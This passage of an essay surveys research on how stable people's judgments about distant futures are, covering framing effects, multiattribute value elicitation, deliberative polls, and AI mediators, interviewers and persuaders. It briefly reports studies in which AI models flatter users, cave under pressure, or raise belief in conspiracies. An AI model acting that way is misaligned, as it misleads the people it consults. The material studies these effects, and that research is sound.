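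These results look more solid than the raw percentages, but they rest on four assumptions, and all of them are doubtful for this study.

A change in someone's answer is a framing effect only if the frame has no bearing on what she prefers. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter is not inconsistent, because the season matters to the choice. Similarly, if someone learned a relevant fact from the reminder, a change in her answer would not be a framing effect.

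The people in the two frames must also be alike. Schubert and colleagues assigned people to versions at random, but asked the question only of those who had given the expected ranking. Slightly fewer people did so after the reminder, so the two groups may differ a little. The choice of whom to count has a large effect. If we count everyone who saw each version, and treat those who were not asked as not finding extinction uniquely bad, about 80% would answer the same way in both versions, and only 24% of them would find extinction uniquely bad.

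The method also assumes that people who give the same answer in both frames are right about what they prefer. This assumption fails if both versions mislead them in the same way. Someone who took the question to be about the number of deaths would give the same answer both times and reveal nothing about how much he values future generations. This is the same problem as shared error in the variance model.

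Finally, the frame must push everyone in the same direction or not at all. Some participants may have noticed the reminder steering them towards an answer and resisted it. If 5% would have found extinction uniquely bad in the control version but not after the reminder, only 63% of people would answer the same way in both versions, and 29% of those would find extinction uniquely bad. If the sample includes any such people, 32% is an upper limit.

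Even if all four assumptions hold, the 32% describes only the people whose answers would not change. The method does not measure what the other 27% prefer. If their preferences are like the rest, 32% is a fair estimate for everyone, but otherwise the overall share could be anywhere between 23.5% and 50.3%, the same gap between the two versions that the method was supposed to resolve.

People who resist a frame often differ from people who follow it. Goldin and Reck applied their method to American employees whose pension plans enrolled them either by default or only on request. The employees whose choices depended on the default were more likely than the others to prefer enrolling. In the extinction study, the people committed to reducing existential risk gave steady answers, but their views were far from typical. If people with such firm commitments make up much of the steady group, the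 group's views are a poor guide to what the 27% would conclude.

Goldin and Reck's method sets much wider limits without the assumption that the reminder pushed everyone the same way. Even if the other three assumptions hold, the British answers are then consistent with anywhere from 0% to 74% of people really finding extinction uniquely bad.

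## Which ways of asking help a person reach a steadier judgment?

Goldin and Reck's method works on answers already collected, so it cannot repair a bad question. Researchers can also change the interview so that people think more carefully while they form a preference. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that if people construct their values during an interview, the interviewer should help them do it well. They thought that survey designers usually behave like archaeologists, trying to uncover something already there, and wanted them to behave like architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value".

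### Building a preference on purpose

Gregory and colleagues, writing about contingent valuation of the environment, believed that people care strongly about clean air or wilderness but do not hold those values in dollars. In a 1979 experiment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was compared with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multiples. A death from alcohol, for example, was rated 0.91 times as bad as the larger loss and 0.89 times as bad as the smaller one. The two groups agreed about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 100.

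The remedy that Gregory and colleagues proposed comes from multiattribute utility theory, which breaks an option into the features people care about, called attributes, and scores each one separately. They described how it could work after a factory pollutes Lake Michigan:

1. List the objectives. The analyst meets three to ten groups with different interests, each of three to seven people, and asks what matters to them about the lake. The analyst then arranges their answers into one list that all the groups accept as complete.
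2. Separate facts from values. Experts estimate how many fish will die, and residents judge how bad that would be.
3. Weigh the attributes one at a time. Residents score each attribute from 0 to 100 between two fixed extremes, and then say how much each attribute matters compared with the others.
4. Combine the scores and weights into a total.
5. Change the weights to see which ones affect the total most.
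6. Return to the groups with the main causes of disagreement, and ask whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together.

The analyst also checks the answers against one another. If a resident says that improvement X is twice as good as Y, and Y is four times as good as Z, the analyst asks whether they also think X is eight times as good as Z.

There is some reason to expect better answers when people score a complex option one attribute at a time. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge such an option as a whole use fewer of its features than they think they do. Separate scores make the other features harder to overlook. Scoring this way may also reduce scope insensitivity, since a resident who has to score 2,000 dead fish and then 4,000 is unlikely to give both the same number.

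However, Gregory and colleagues knew of no one who had used the method for contingent valuation. In a very small later trial, reported in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen (2013) had two managers of oyster habitats learn the method on an unrelated task, practise it on a familiar decision, and then apply it to their own problem. The managers' weights seemed free of the usual tendency to favour whatever is best on the most important attribute.

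### Objectives people leave out

The first step, listing what matters, is harder than it looks because people forget much of what they care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked every objective relevant to them on a longer list and marked the ones they had already written down.

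| Decision | Students | Ticked objectives they had listed | Ticked objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, after a week's thought | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including many that were important to them. In the second study, 35% failed to list the objective they later ranked first, and 79% missed at least one of their top five.

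The students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time, and Bond and colleagues had told them to think about their objectives repeatedly for a week. The students later rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. Objectives they had listed averaged 7.4, and objectives they had missed averaged 6.8.

The longer list may have suggested objectives that the students didn't already have. As a partial check, Bond and colleagues included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so students were not calling everything important. But a plausible objective could still have become important to some of them only when they read it.

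*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010) reports that students listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they saw the names of categories. Challenging students to do better also helped if they were warned that important objectives were missing.

These students had applied to business schools or were interviewing for internships. Someone who hears about future B for the first time will probably forget at least as many objectives as they did. An AI could prompt her with category names such as health, relationships and freedom, without supplying the objectives themselves.

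### Scoring futures A and B

Suppose a respondent using the full procedure settles on four attributes: ageing, whether people live in real surroundings, later generations' freedom to choose another way of life, and the number of people. The AI estimates each future's score on each attribute, from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 100 for the best.

To weight the attributes, the AI asks her to imagine a future that has the worst outcome on all four. She can improve one attribute from worst to best. She picks ageing, and that improvement gets 100 points. She then says how much each of the other improvements, or swings, matters by comparison.

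| Attribute | Worst outcome (0) | Best outcome (100) | Future A | Future B | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | People age as they do now | Nobody ages | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Real surroundings | Everyone lives in a simulation | Nobody does | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Freedom to choose another life | None | Complete | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Number of people | Ten billion | A trillion | 0 | 100 | 20 |

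Her points add up to 250, so ageing has a weight of 100/250, or 0.40, and the others have weights of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. Each future's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by these weights:

A = 0.32 × 100 + 0.20 × 80 = 48

B = 0.40 × 100 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.08 × 100 = 54

Future B wins by 6 points, but a change to any one of three weights would reverse the result.

| Change to her points | Future A | Future B |
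|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 54 |
| Real surroundings get 100 instead of 80 | 52 | 50 |
| Freedom gets 100 instead of 50 | 53 | 50 |
| Number of people gets 0 instead of 20 | 52 | 50 |

With the other points unchanged, A takes the lead if real surroundings get more than 95 points, freedom gets more than 80, or the number of people gets fewer than 5. The AI should therefore ask her next whether living in a simulation matters nearly as much to her as ageing, and whether she gives the extra 990 billion people any weight.

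She may not be able to give exact points, and the AI need not insist on them. *Preference Programming* reviews methods that work with incomplete information about preferences, and concludes that they may do better than conventional decision analysis when questioning people is expensive. Suppose she offers ranges of 70 to 90 points for real surroundings, 40 to 60 for freedom and 10 to 30 for the number of people. If she changes only one of these within its range, B stays ahead. But at 90, 60 and 10, A leads by 53 to 49. Her ranges therefore don't settle the choice, and her exact points made her look more decided than she was.

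Forgetting an objective can matter just as much. If she remembers that she also cares how gently people could move into their new way of life and gives this 40 points, and the AI scores A at 90 and B at 40 on it, then A leads by 54 to 52.

Adding up the scores is valid only if the value of a change in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, as Gülüm, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) explain in *Intertemporal Judgements in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*. Our respondent might welcome the end of ageing in real surroundings but find it only half as valuable in a simulation, where life without end could feel like a trap. In that case B's total falls from 54 to 34. An AI could discover this by asking about the end of ageing in each setting separately, and then use a more complicated formula.

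Even carefully chosen weights can be insensitive to scope. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reports that people trading one attribute against another tend to judge how important each kind of thing is and overlook how much of it is at stake. The respondent gave 20 points to a rise from ten billion people to a trillion. If she would also give 20 points to a rise to 11 billion, she is weighting the idea of a larger population, and the AI should not treat her points as a measure of how much she values 990 billion extra lives.

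### Energy policy in West Germany

Researchers in West Germany tried methods like these on decisions with effects decades away. In 1982 the government asked a team at the Jülich nuclear research centre to find out which energy policies the public could accept. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (1987) describes how the team began with the objectives of nine organisations, including churches, industry and trade unions. A federation of citizens' environmental groups refused to take part.

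Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, reports that the industrialists' list was mostly about costs, security of supply and markets. The Catholic Church's list included the self-determination of future generations and the avoidance of irreversible changes to human identity, either of which could be used unchanged in a comparison of futures A and B. The researchers merged all the lists into one. Each organisation could accept the merged list because it could give any unwanted item a weight of zero.

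The researchers then organised 24 groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens, who got paid leave from work to attend a four-day seminar. The groups compared four scenarios for energy supply in 2000 and 2030, two with a large role for nuclear power and two without it. Citizens rated the scenarios on each criterion, weighted the criteria and recommended a scenario.

In *An empirical investigation of citizens' preferences among four energy scenarios* (1984), most participants recommended one of the more moderate scenarios. Renn, Stegelmann and colleagues then used a simplified multiattribute model to calculate which scenario each person's own answers favoured. For more than 40% of participants, it was the most antinuclear one. The researchers found this surprising and thought it came partly from how people processed the information and partly from group influence.

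The calculation does not show which answer was wrong. The criteria may have left out a sound objection that some citizens had to the antinuclear scenario, or those citizens may have recommended a moderate scenario because a compromise is easy to defend.

In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (1990), Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel report on two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy, which they held with selected members of the West German public. The forums combined group discussion with formal scoring and weighting, while experts supplied the facts. Participants' formal and intuitive answers often conflicted. They were eager to resolve these conflicts themselves and did so, moving towards more moderate options in the process.

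This is good evidence that ordinary people can handle the procedure and are willing to change their minds, but weaker evidence that they ended up with the right answer. Whether an option is moderate depends on what else is on the list, so the choice of options could have caused some of the movement. Futures A and B have no option between them. If an AI added a future C, in which people age slowly and can choose whether to live in a simulation, many respondents might move to it because it is in the middle. They might also prefer it on its merits, just as someone might think the best lifespan is 150 years.

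The forums were also too expensive and slow for large samples, so Keeney and colleagues expected researchers to use them mainly with opinion leaders and representatives of interest groups. An AI that could interview people individually might remove much of that expense, but it would then influence millions of judgments in the same way.

### Smaller changes to the question

One technique that takes only a few extra minutes is to show people their options side by side. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the undamaged one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could tell that 10,000 entries was not many.

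Baron reports a similar benefit for public policy. In two sets of experiments, people's answers reflected the amount at stake better when they compared two programmes than when they considered one alone. Asking for a yes-or-no vote on a single programme did not help. In a large survey, people would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one when they named their own amount, but only 34% more when they answered yes or no to a stated price.

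People who see both numbers may still not use them sensibly, as Caviola and colleagues found in their comparisons of civilisations. Side-by-side comparison can also worsen focalism by fixing a respondent's attention on the simulation.

In another simple technique, unit asking, Hsee and colleagues (2013) asked potential donors how much they would give to help one needy person before asking how much they would give to help a whole group. Donations to the group rose in hypothetical scenarios and in real fund-raisers. The researchers explained that donors ignored the size of the group when they named the first amount, then tried to be consistent with it.

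This explanation is a reason for caution, because a first answer also set the level for later ones in the noise experiments. Suppose a woman says she would pay a tax of one cent a year for one more person to live in future B. For a trillion people, that rate comes to $10 billion a year, which she would refuse to pay. Unit asking exposes the conflict, but it does not show whether she should lower the first figure or accept that each person matters less to her when the number is large.

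An AI could also ask in several formats and then help the person reconcile the answers. In Baron's example, someone values a medical treatment at $50 or at two hours of her time, so she should value her time at about $25 an hour. If she says $10, the interviewer points out the mismatch and asks her to think again. People who use this technique say that it removes inconsistencies, which they assume come from slips or unclear questions.

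Asking a respondent to reconcile conflicting answers only adds another frame, as Bernheim and Rangel objected. But it has an advantage over averaging the answers, because she has to say why she is changing one of them. "I forgot that the treatment hurts" is a better reason to trust her new answer than "I wanted the numbers to match". An AI should record the reason along with the answer.

Vivid descriptions may help people express values that questionnaires miss. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, had 60 people read a short story about the dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest and write about how it made them feel and why. In another task, 48 people decided whether to allow the logging of a rare pine whose bark could put half of patients with certain cancers into remission. Tasks like these brought out a wider range of moral and other non-economic values. They worked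 best when the emotional tone was subtle and uncontroversial.

The writer of a story still decides what readers feel first. One story about future B could follow a woman who has dinner with her great-great-grandparents, and another could follow a child who learns that the sea is a simulation. Both could be accurate. An AI should use several stories and check whether their order changes the person's judgment. Virtual reality could add to the stories, but only by showing the simulated surroundings.

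### Is a steadier answer a truer one?

A procedure can make someone consistent simply by giving her a list and a formula. Once the respondent in the worked example has accepted four attributes and a rule for adding them up, her answers about A and B can hardly contradict each other. Because the consistency comes from the rule, a different list might have made her just as consistent in favour of A. Gülüm and colleagues note that even the scope of the objectives can distort the weights, for example when one broad aim replaces several narrower ones.

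Some values do not fit the formula because, as Baron points out, many people treat them as absolute and refuse to trade them for anything. A man who thinks it wrong to raise children in a simulation, whatever they gain, cannot express this as 80 points. If the AI insists on a number, it will record a willingness to compromise that he does not have. Satterfield had a similar worry that people may keep quiet about spiritual or moral convictions when interviewers expect tidy reasons, because they are afraid of sounding foolish.

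Whoever writes the list can also influence the result. Renn warned that analysts who already know the options usually define the criteria so that the option they intuitively favour comes out best. His team therefore settled its criteria before turning to the scenarios. An AI that has already estimated the cost of B should likewise ask people for their objectives before describing either future.

Gregory and colleagues admitted that their method, like every other, would affect the values it elicited, but defended it on the grounds that the process leaves a record others can inspect. When there is no correct answer to compare a method's results with, they proposed checking whether the results change when something relevant changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. Baron, who like Fischhoff believed that people have values beneath the answers they construct, was more hopeful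 than many psychologists that better methods could approximate those values with less error.

A demanding test would have two interviewers question the same person several months apart, each drawing up a list of objectives with her from scratch. If she favoured B both times, for much the same reasons, her answer would depend little on either list. If she favoured B with one interviewer and A with the other, each answer would be steady only under the procedure that produced it.

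There is little evidence from far or strange futures. The German studies asked people to look ahead almost half a century, much further than the studies of internships and oyster beds, but they concerned power stations rather than a new way of living. Caviola and colleagues' civilisations were stranger, but participants only compared them side by side and did not go through a full procedure. Gülüm and colleagues suggest many ways to correct errors in judgments about the future, such as having people imagine several scenarios, but say these still need testing in decisions with several objectives.

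They also note that projection bias may lead people to choose objectives that suit present conditions but won't suit later ones, a problem that is likely to grow with the length of the plan. Better interviews can remind today's respondents of objectives they forgot to mention, but cannot add the ones people will acquire after living in future B for a century.

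## Does deliberation, with other people or with an AI, uncover judgments or make them?

A respondent who works through her objectives with an interviewer hears from only one other person. Neighbours, opponents and experts could raise considerations that neither of them thought of. Supporters of deliberation, in which people weigh reasons together before deciding, hope that it reveals what people would think if they had time and good information. But the other participants, the briefing papers or the person running the discussion could also create the opinions that people end up with. So could an AI that joins or leads the discussion.

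### Hearing the other frame

The political scientist James Druckman (2004) tested whether discussion weakens framing effects. He gave people problems that had two equivalent wordings, including the disease problem. Some people read one wording and answered alone, some also read the opposite wording, and some discussed the problem in a small group whose members had read either the same wording or different ones. People who read one wording and answered alone showed the usual framing effects. These effects shrank or disappeared among people who read both wordings or talked in a mixed group. They weakened less among people whose group had all read the same wording.

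An AI could copy the mixed groups by bringing together people who first heard about future B through the woman dining with her great-great-grandparents and people who first heard about it through the child and the simulated sea. If the two sets of people then agreed, they would not necessarily have found a preference they already had, because after a mixed discussion everyone is answering the same combined question. The two wordings of the disease problem cover everything there is to say, but for a whole future, somebody has to choose which descriptions go into the mixture.

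### A weekend in Dallas

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had looked into an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then take the same survey again.

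*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up one of the largest of these polls. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys without attending. Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided Republicans and Democrats at the start. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 20 of the 26, and some groups had moved by 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly changed.

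Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and their remaining change was no longer clearly different from the control group's. Some opinion changes in other polls have lasted better. In a 2022 poll on election rules, Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% during the event and was still 38% three months later.

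Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversal undermines the method. They think a deliberative poll shows what people recommend while the arguments are fresh, and that people later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news. A sceptic could reply that the opinions depended on being at the hotel. Researchers could test this by giving the participants the briefing papers again. If they had only forgotten the arguments, a reminder should bring their considered opinions back without another weekend of group discussion.

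One difference remained a year after the event, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to greater political engagement. Deliberation may therefore have a longer-lasting effect on how people choose than on their opinions about particular policies.

It is also unclear what moves people during a discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups shifted in the direction of the support members expressed, and shifted more when members justified it well. The novelty of an argument had no such effect. Deliberators seem to respond to good reasons, which favours the hopeful view. But if deliberation worked mainly by supplying considerations people had overlooked, new arguments should have mattered more.

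### Assemblies on AI

Members of the public have deliberated about AI at several recent events. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial decisions, but were open to it if the agents protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before acting. A month earlier, the lab had convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss regulating AI systems that make decisions about work, health care and housing. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, also from the lab, there were control groups of 273 and 67 people. In Switzerland, a citizens' assembly of 40 people met for four days and produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, according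 to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

A control group can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, but not that different briefing papers would have changed them in the same way. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues in which participants became more supportive of using AI in official decisions after learning about specific uses. Someone chose those uses, and examples of failures might have reduced support.

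In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. That decision is closer to a choice between futures A and B than a question about housing algorithms is.

### An AI as mediator or interviewer

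In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained an AI to mediate between people in Britain who disagreed about political and social questions. Members of a small group wrote their opinions, and the AI drafted statements it predicted the group would endorse. The members criticised a draft and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators (56% to 44% in the main comparison), and many moved towards a shared position.

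Tessler and colleagues measured agreement around the time of the discussion, so their results don't show whether it lasted. An AI that looks for statements people will endorse may find what they have in common, or it may find wording vague enough for everyone to accept. To tell these apart, researchers could ask participants a month later what the statement implies for a particular case. If one participant thinks it allows children to be born in a simulation and another thinks it forbids this, they agreed only on the wording.

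Later studies gave the AI other roles. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had some of 1,173 Americans use a chatbot to prepare for a group discussion. The chatbot helped them organise their thoughts without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had not prepared, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected alone. The chatbot users also reported more empathy for members who disagreed. These measures concern how people argued, so they don't show whether the resulting judgments lasted.

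Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate in people's place. The agents moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented. But an agent had more influence if its instructions told it to be wordier or less cooperative, so the outcome depended partly on how much an agent talked, which is unrelated to people's values. Most of the 746 people who tried the process would rather have taken part themselves, though they thought the agents useful and fair.

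Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used an AI interviewer to collect people's values instead of their opinions. A chatbot asks a person how an AI should respond in a difficult case, such as a request for advice about abortion, and then asks for the reasons behind the answer. It summarises on a card what the person thinks is worth paying attention to in such cases. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person became wiser. When enough participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form a moral graph, and the values that rank highest in it guide the AI.

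They tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not favour their own value. When participants judge which value is wiser, they come close to stating an idealised preference, because they are judging which value a person would hold after growing. But the percentages measure satisfaction, not whether a second interview would produce the same card.

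One study with an AI interviewer did measure stability. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, then used the transcripts to build an AI model of each person. The participants answered a standard social survey twice, two weeks apart. Their answers matched about 81% of the time, and the models matched their first answers about 69% of the time. These figures help in judging how well an AI can predict someone, but they don't show whether the interview made anyone's opinions steadier, because every participant was interviewed. The survey also covered familiar subjects rather than unprecedented futures.

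### Defending a choice one did not make

The moral graph relies on people to object when a summary of their values is wrong, but research on choice blindness gives reason to doubt that they will.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the other one. Most people did not notice the swap, and many explained their choice by citing a feature of the face they had rejected. One person mentioned liking the earrings, although the face they had chosen had none.

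Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, then asked what happens to the preference afterwards. In a new experiment with faces, people chose from the same pairs again. They repeated their choice 93% of the time when the experimenters had not switched it, but only 56% of the time when they had. People also rated the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen above the ones they had actually chosen. In an experiment with gambles, people chose between a certain loss and a risky one, then saw some of their answers reversed. Few noticed, and their later choices shifted towards the reversed answers.

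In the weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, researchers asked people on the streets of two cities which of two political coalitions they would vote for and had them mark their views on 12 issues, such as whether to raise petrol tax. The experimenter then secretly swapped in answers that favoured the other coalition and asked participants to explain some of these. Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers, and 91% accepted a total score that favoured the other coalition. When asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched to the other coalition and 22% had gone from a firm choice to undecided. The researchers gave no arguments, so the participants had persuaded themselves.

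These results do not show how long the changes last. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the competing influences of ordinary life might undo them, and stating an intention on the street is different from voting. The results also do not show that the Swedish voters had no values. A man who wants cleaner air and cheap travel can argue sincerely for a higher petrol tax or a lower one. On Zaller's account, the false answer would bring to mind his reasons for one side and not the other.

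In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with the kind of feedback that companies use to train AI. Fifty people each chose the better AI answer in 20 pairs. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer as their choice, they praised it as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

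Some participants noticed that their answers had been switched but did not object. Wu counted 40% of participants as showing some awareness, and nine who had never objected to a switch described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the original answer better than the one on the screen. Participants had less at stake than they would in a decision about the future, and may have assumed that the website had made a mistake.

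Wu also trained AI models on human preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them halved the strength of the signal the models learned, but hardly changed the usual accuracy score. Ordinary training doesn't reverse people's choices, though, and the people in Wu's experiment clicked before their choices were switched. For an AI that consults people, the larger worry is the step after the click, when it tells them what they supposedly think. Replacing people with AI judges would not solve the problem. Most of the 15 AI models that Wu tested detected when someone misreported their choices, but a typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time when someone pressed it to reconsider.

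An AI interviewer could measure this weakness by reading back a summary with one value reversed in a few interviews, with participants who had agreed beforehand to some deception. If most people accepted the false summary, their acceptance of the true ones would be weak evidence too.

### How far an AI moves opinions

An AI can change someone's mind without tricks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

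How much an AI changes people's views also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved others by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into such a conversation. But an AI that consults people about futures A and B would be holding that kind of long, focused conversation.

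Suppose 1,000 people split evenly between A and B, and an AI arguing for one side wins over 21% of the people who favoured the other. Then 605 people end up favouring B if the AI argues for B, and 395 if it argues for A. The effect could be larger or smaller for a choice between futures than for economic policy.

An AI that tries to be neutral also changes people's views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and a control group discussed travel. Of those who discussed policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on the 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in those polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the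 AI's influence was broadly desirable.

But unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls and grew by 0.03 after the AI conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that AI models, unlike strangers in a discussion group, tend to tell people what they want to hear.

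Some of these changes last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory they had described reduced people's belief in it by about 20%, and the effect had not faded two months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and others found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of AI conversations on political opinions remained after a month.

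People cannot easily tell good influence from bad while it is happening. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. Participants whose AI argued for the theory found the AI more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those whose AI argued against it. So a respondent may feel that a conversation helped her see what she really thinks, but that feeling is poor evidence that it did.

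### Telling discovery from manufacture

This evidence fits Fischhoff's view that people make specific judgments out of values they already have. The participants in Dallas responded to reasons, and the Swedish voters used their own arguments to defend answers they had not given. Which considerations shape the judgment depends on who is in the room and what they read, or on which answer the experimenter hands back. The procedure will probably matter even more for future B, because respondents bring few considerations of their own to it.

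Three kinds of evidence would suggest that deliberation uncovers judgments rather than making them. One is that people reach the same conclusion from different starting points and with different helpers. An AI could test this by randomly assigning people to one of two opening stories about B and one of two interviewers, then asking them again a month later. The table shows the percentage who favour B in three invented results.

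| Opening story | Interviewer | Same endpoint | Interviewer decides | Story decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with great-great-grandparents | 1 | 59 | 71 | 70 |
| Dinner with great-great-grandparents | 2 | 61 | 42 | 68 |
| Child and simulated sea | 1 | 60 | 69 | 41 |
| Child and simulated sea | 2 | 58 | 40 | 43 |

Only the "same endpoint" column is evidence that deliberation uncovers judgments, and only if the two interviewers differ in ways that could affect people's answers. The six AI models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment moved opinions by similar amounts, but AI models often share political leanings, so their agreement could be a shared error. A human facilitator who dislikes the idea of simulated lives and one who welcomes it would make a better pair.

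Persistence also counts as evidence, but it can mislead in both directions. The Dallas participants' opinions faded although they had formed them carefully, while people shown the wrong face went on preferring it. The best sign is that a judgment holds up against new arguments, since a planted preference may last only because nobody has challenged it.

The last kind of evidence is whether people still endorse their judgment once they know what influenced it. The AI would tell a respondent which story she had read first, show her the one she had missed, and explain how people with the other interviewer had answered. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy beliefs, so telling people about an influence can undo it. But the respondent might stand by her answer only because she has already defended it aloud, so someone other than the original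 interviewer should ask whether she still endorses it and why. Her endorsement is stronger evidence if her reasons don't come from the story or the interviewer.

None of the deliberation or AI interview experiments described here applied all three tests to the same people. Respondents could also pass the tests on one part of a question and fail them on another. For example, their verdict on B might depend on the interviewer, while in every version they insisted that nobody should be born into a simulation they cannot leave.

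## What should an AI do when the answers stay unstable?

Suppose an AI runs the test with two opening stories and two interviewers, and the result depends on which story people read. About 69% favour future B after reading about the dinner with great-great-grandparents, compared with about 42% after the story about the child and the simulated sea. In both groups, nine in ten say that nobody should be born into a simulation they cannot leave. Interviewing more people would make these figures more precise but would not remove the gap. The AI still has to choose, because the first stage of the 300-year plan is due. Building B would close off A, and doing nothing would leave people living much as they would in A.

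The AI could follow what people say now, or what they would say after ideal reflection. It could act only on judgments that stay the same however the question is asked, or ask people how the decision should be made instead of which future they want. It could also base its decisions on something other than preferences.

### Following what people say now

The best argument for following people's current judgment is that the choice belongs to them. An election result stands even though campaigns sway voters and voters sometimes choose badly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a similar rule between friends. If Fred has heard the argument against his plan and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere for others' own good. Yudkowsky did not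 extend the rule to powerful AI. A genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish, then granted it because he told it to stop arguing, would not be helping him.

The argument is weaker for a 300-year plan because the trillion people in B have no vote, whereas voters live under the governments they elect and can replace them.

When a person's preference changes, it is also unclear which one counts as current. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, a mixture or neither, and answer that it depends on whether reflection or fatigue changed her mind. If she has not formed a view yet, the AI should show her more cases first.

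The AI cannot simply trust a person's newest answer or the one they took longest to give. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated comparisons were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Answers also went out of date. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session made more errors as the number of later comparisons grew, for the participants whose answers were least stable.

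A defender could reply that societies handle this by making a decision on a fixed date and voting again later. That works for decisions people can revisit, but they can't revisit the first stage of B.

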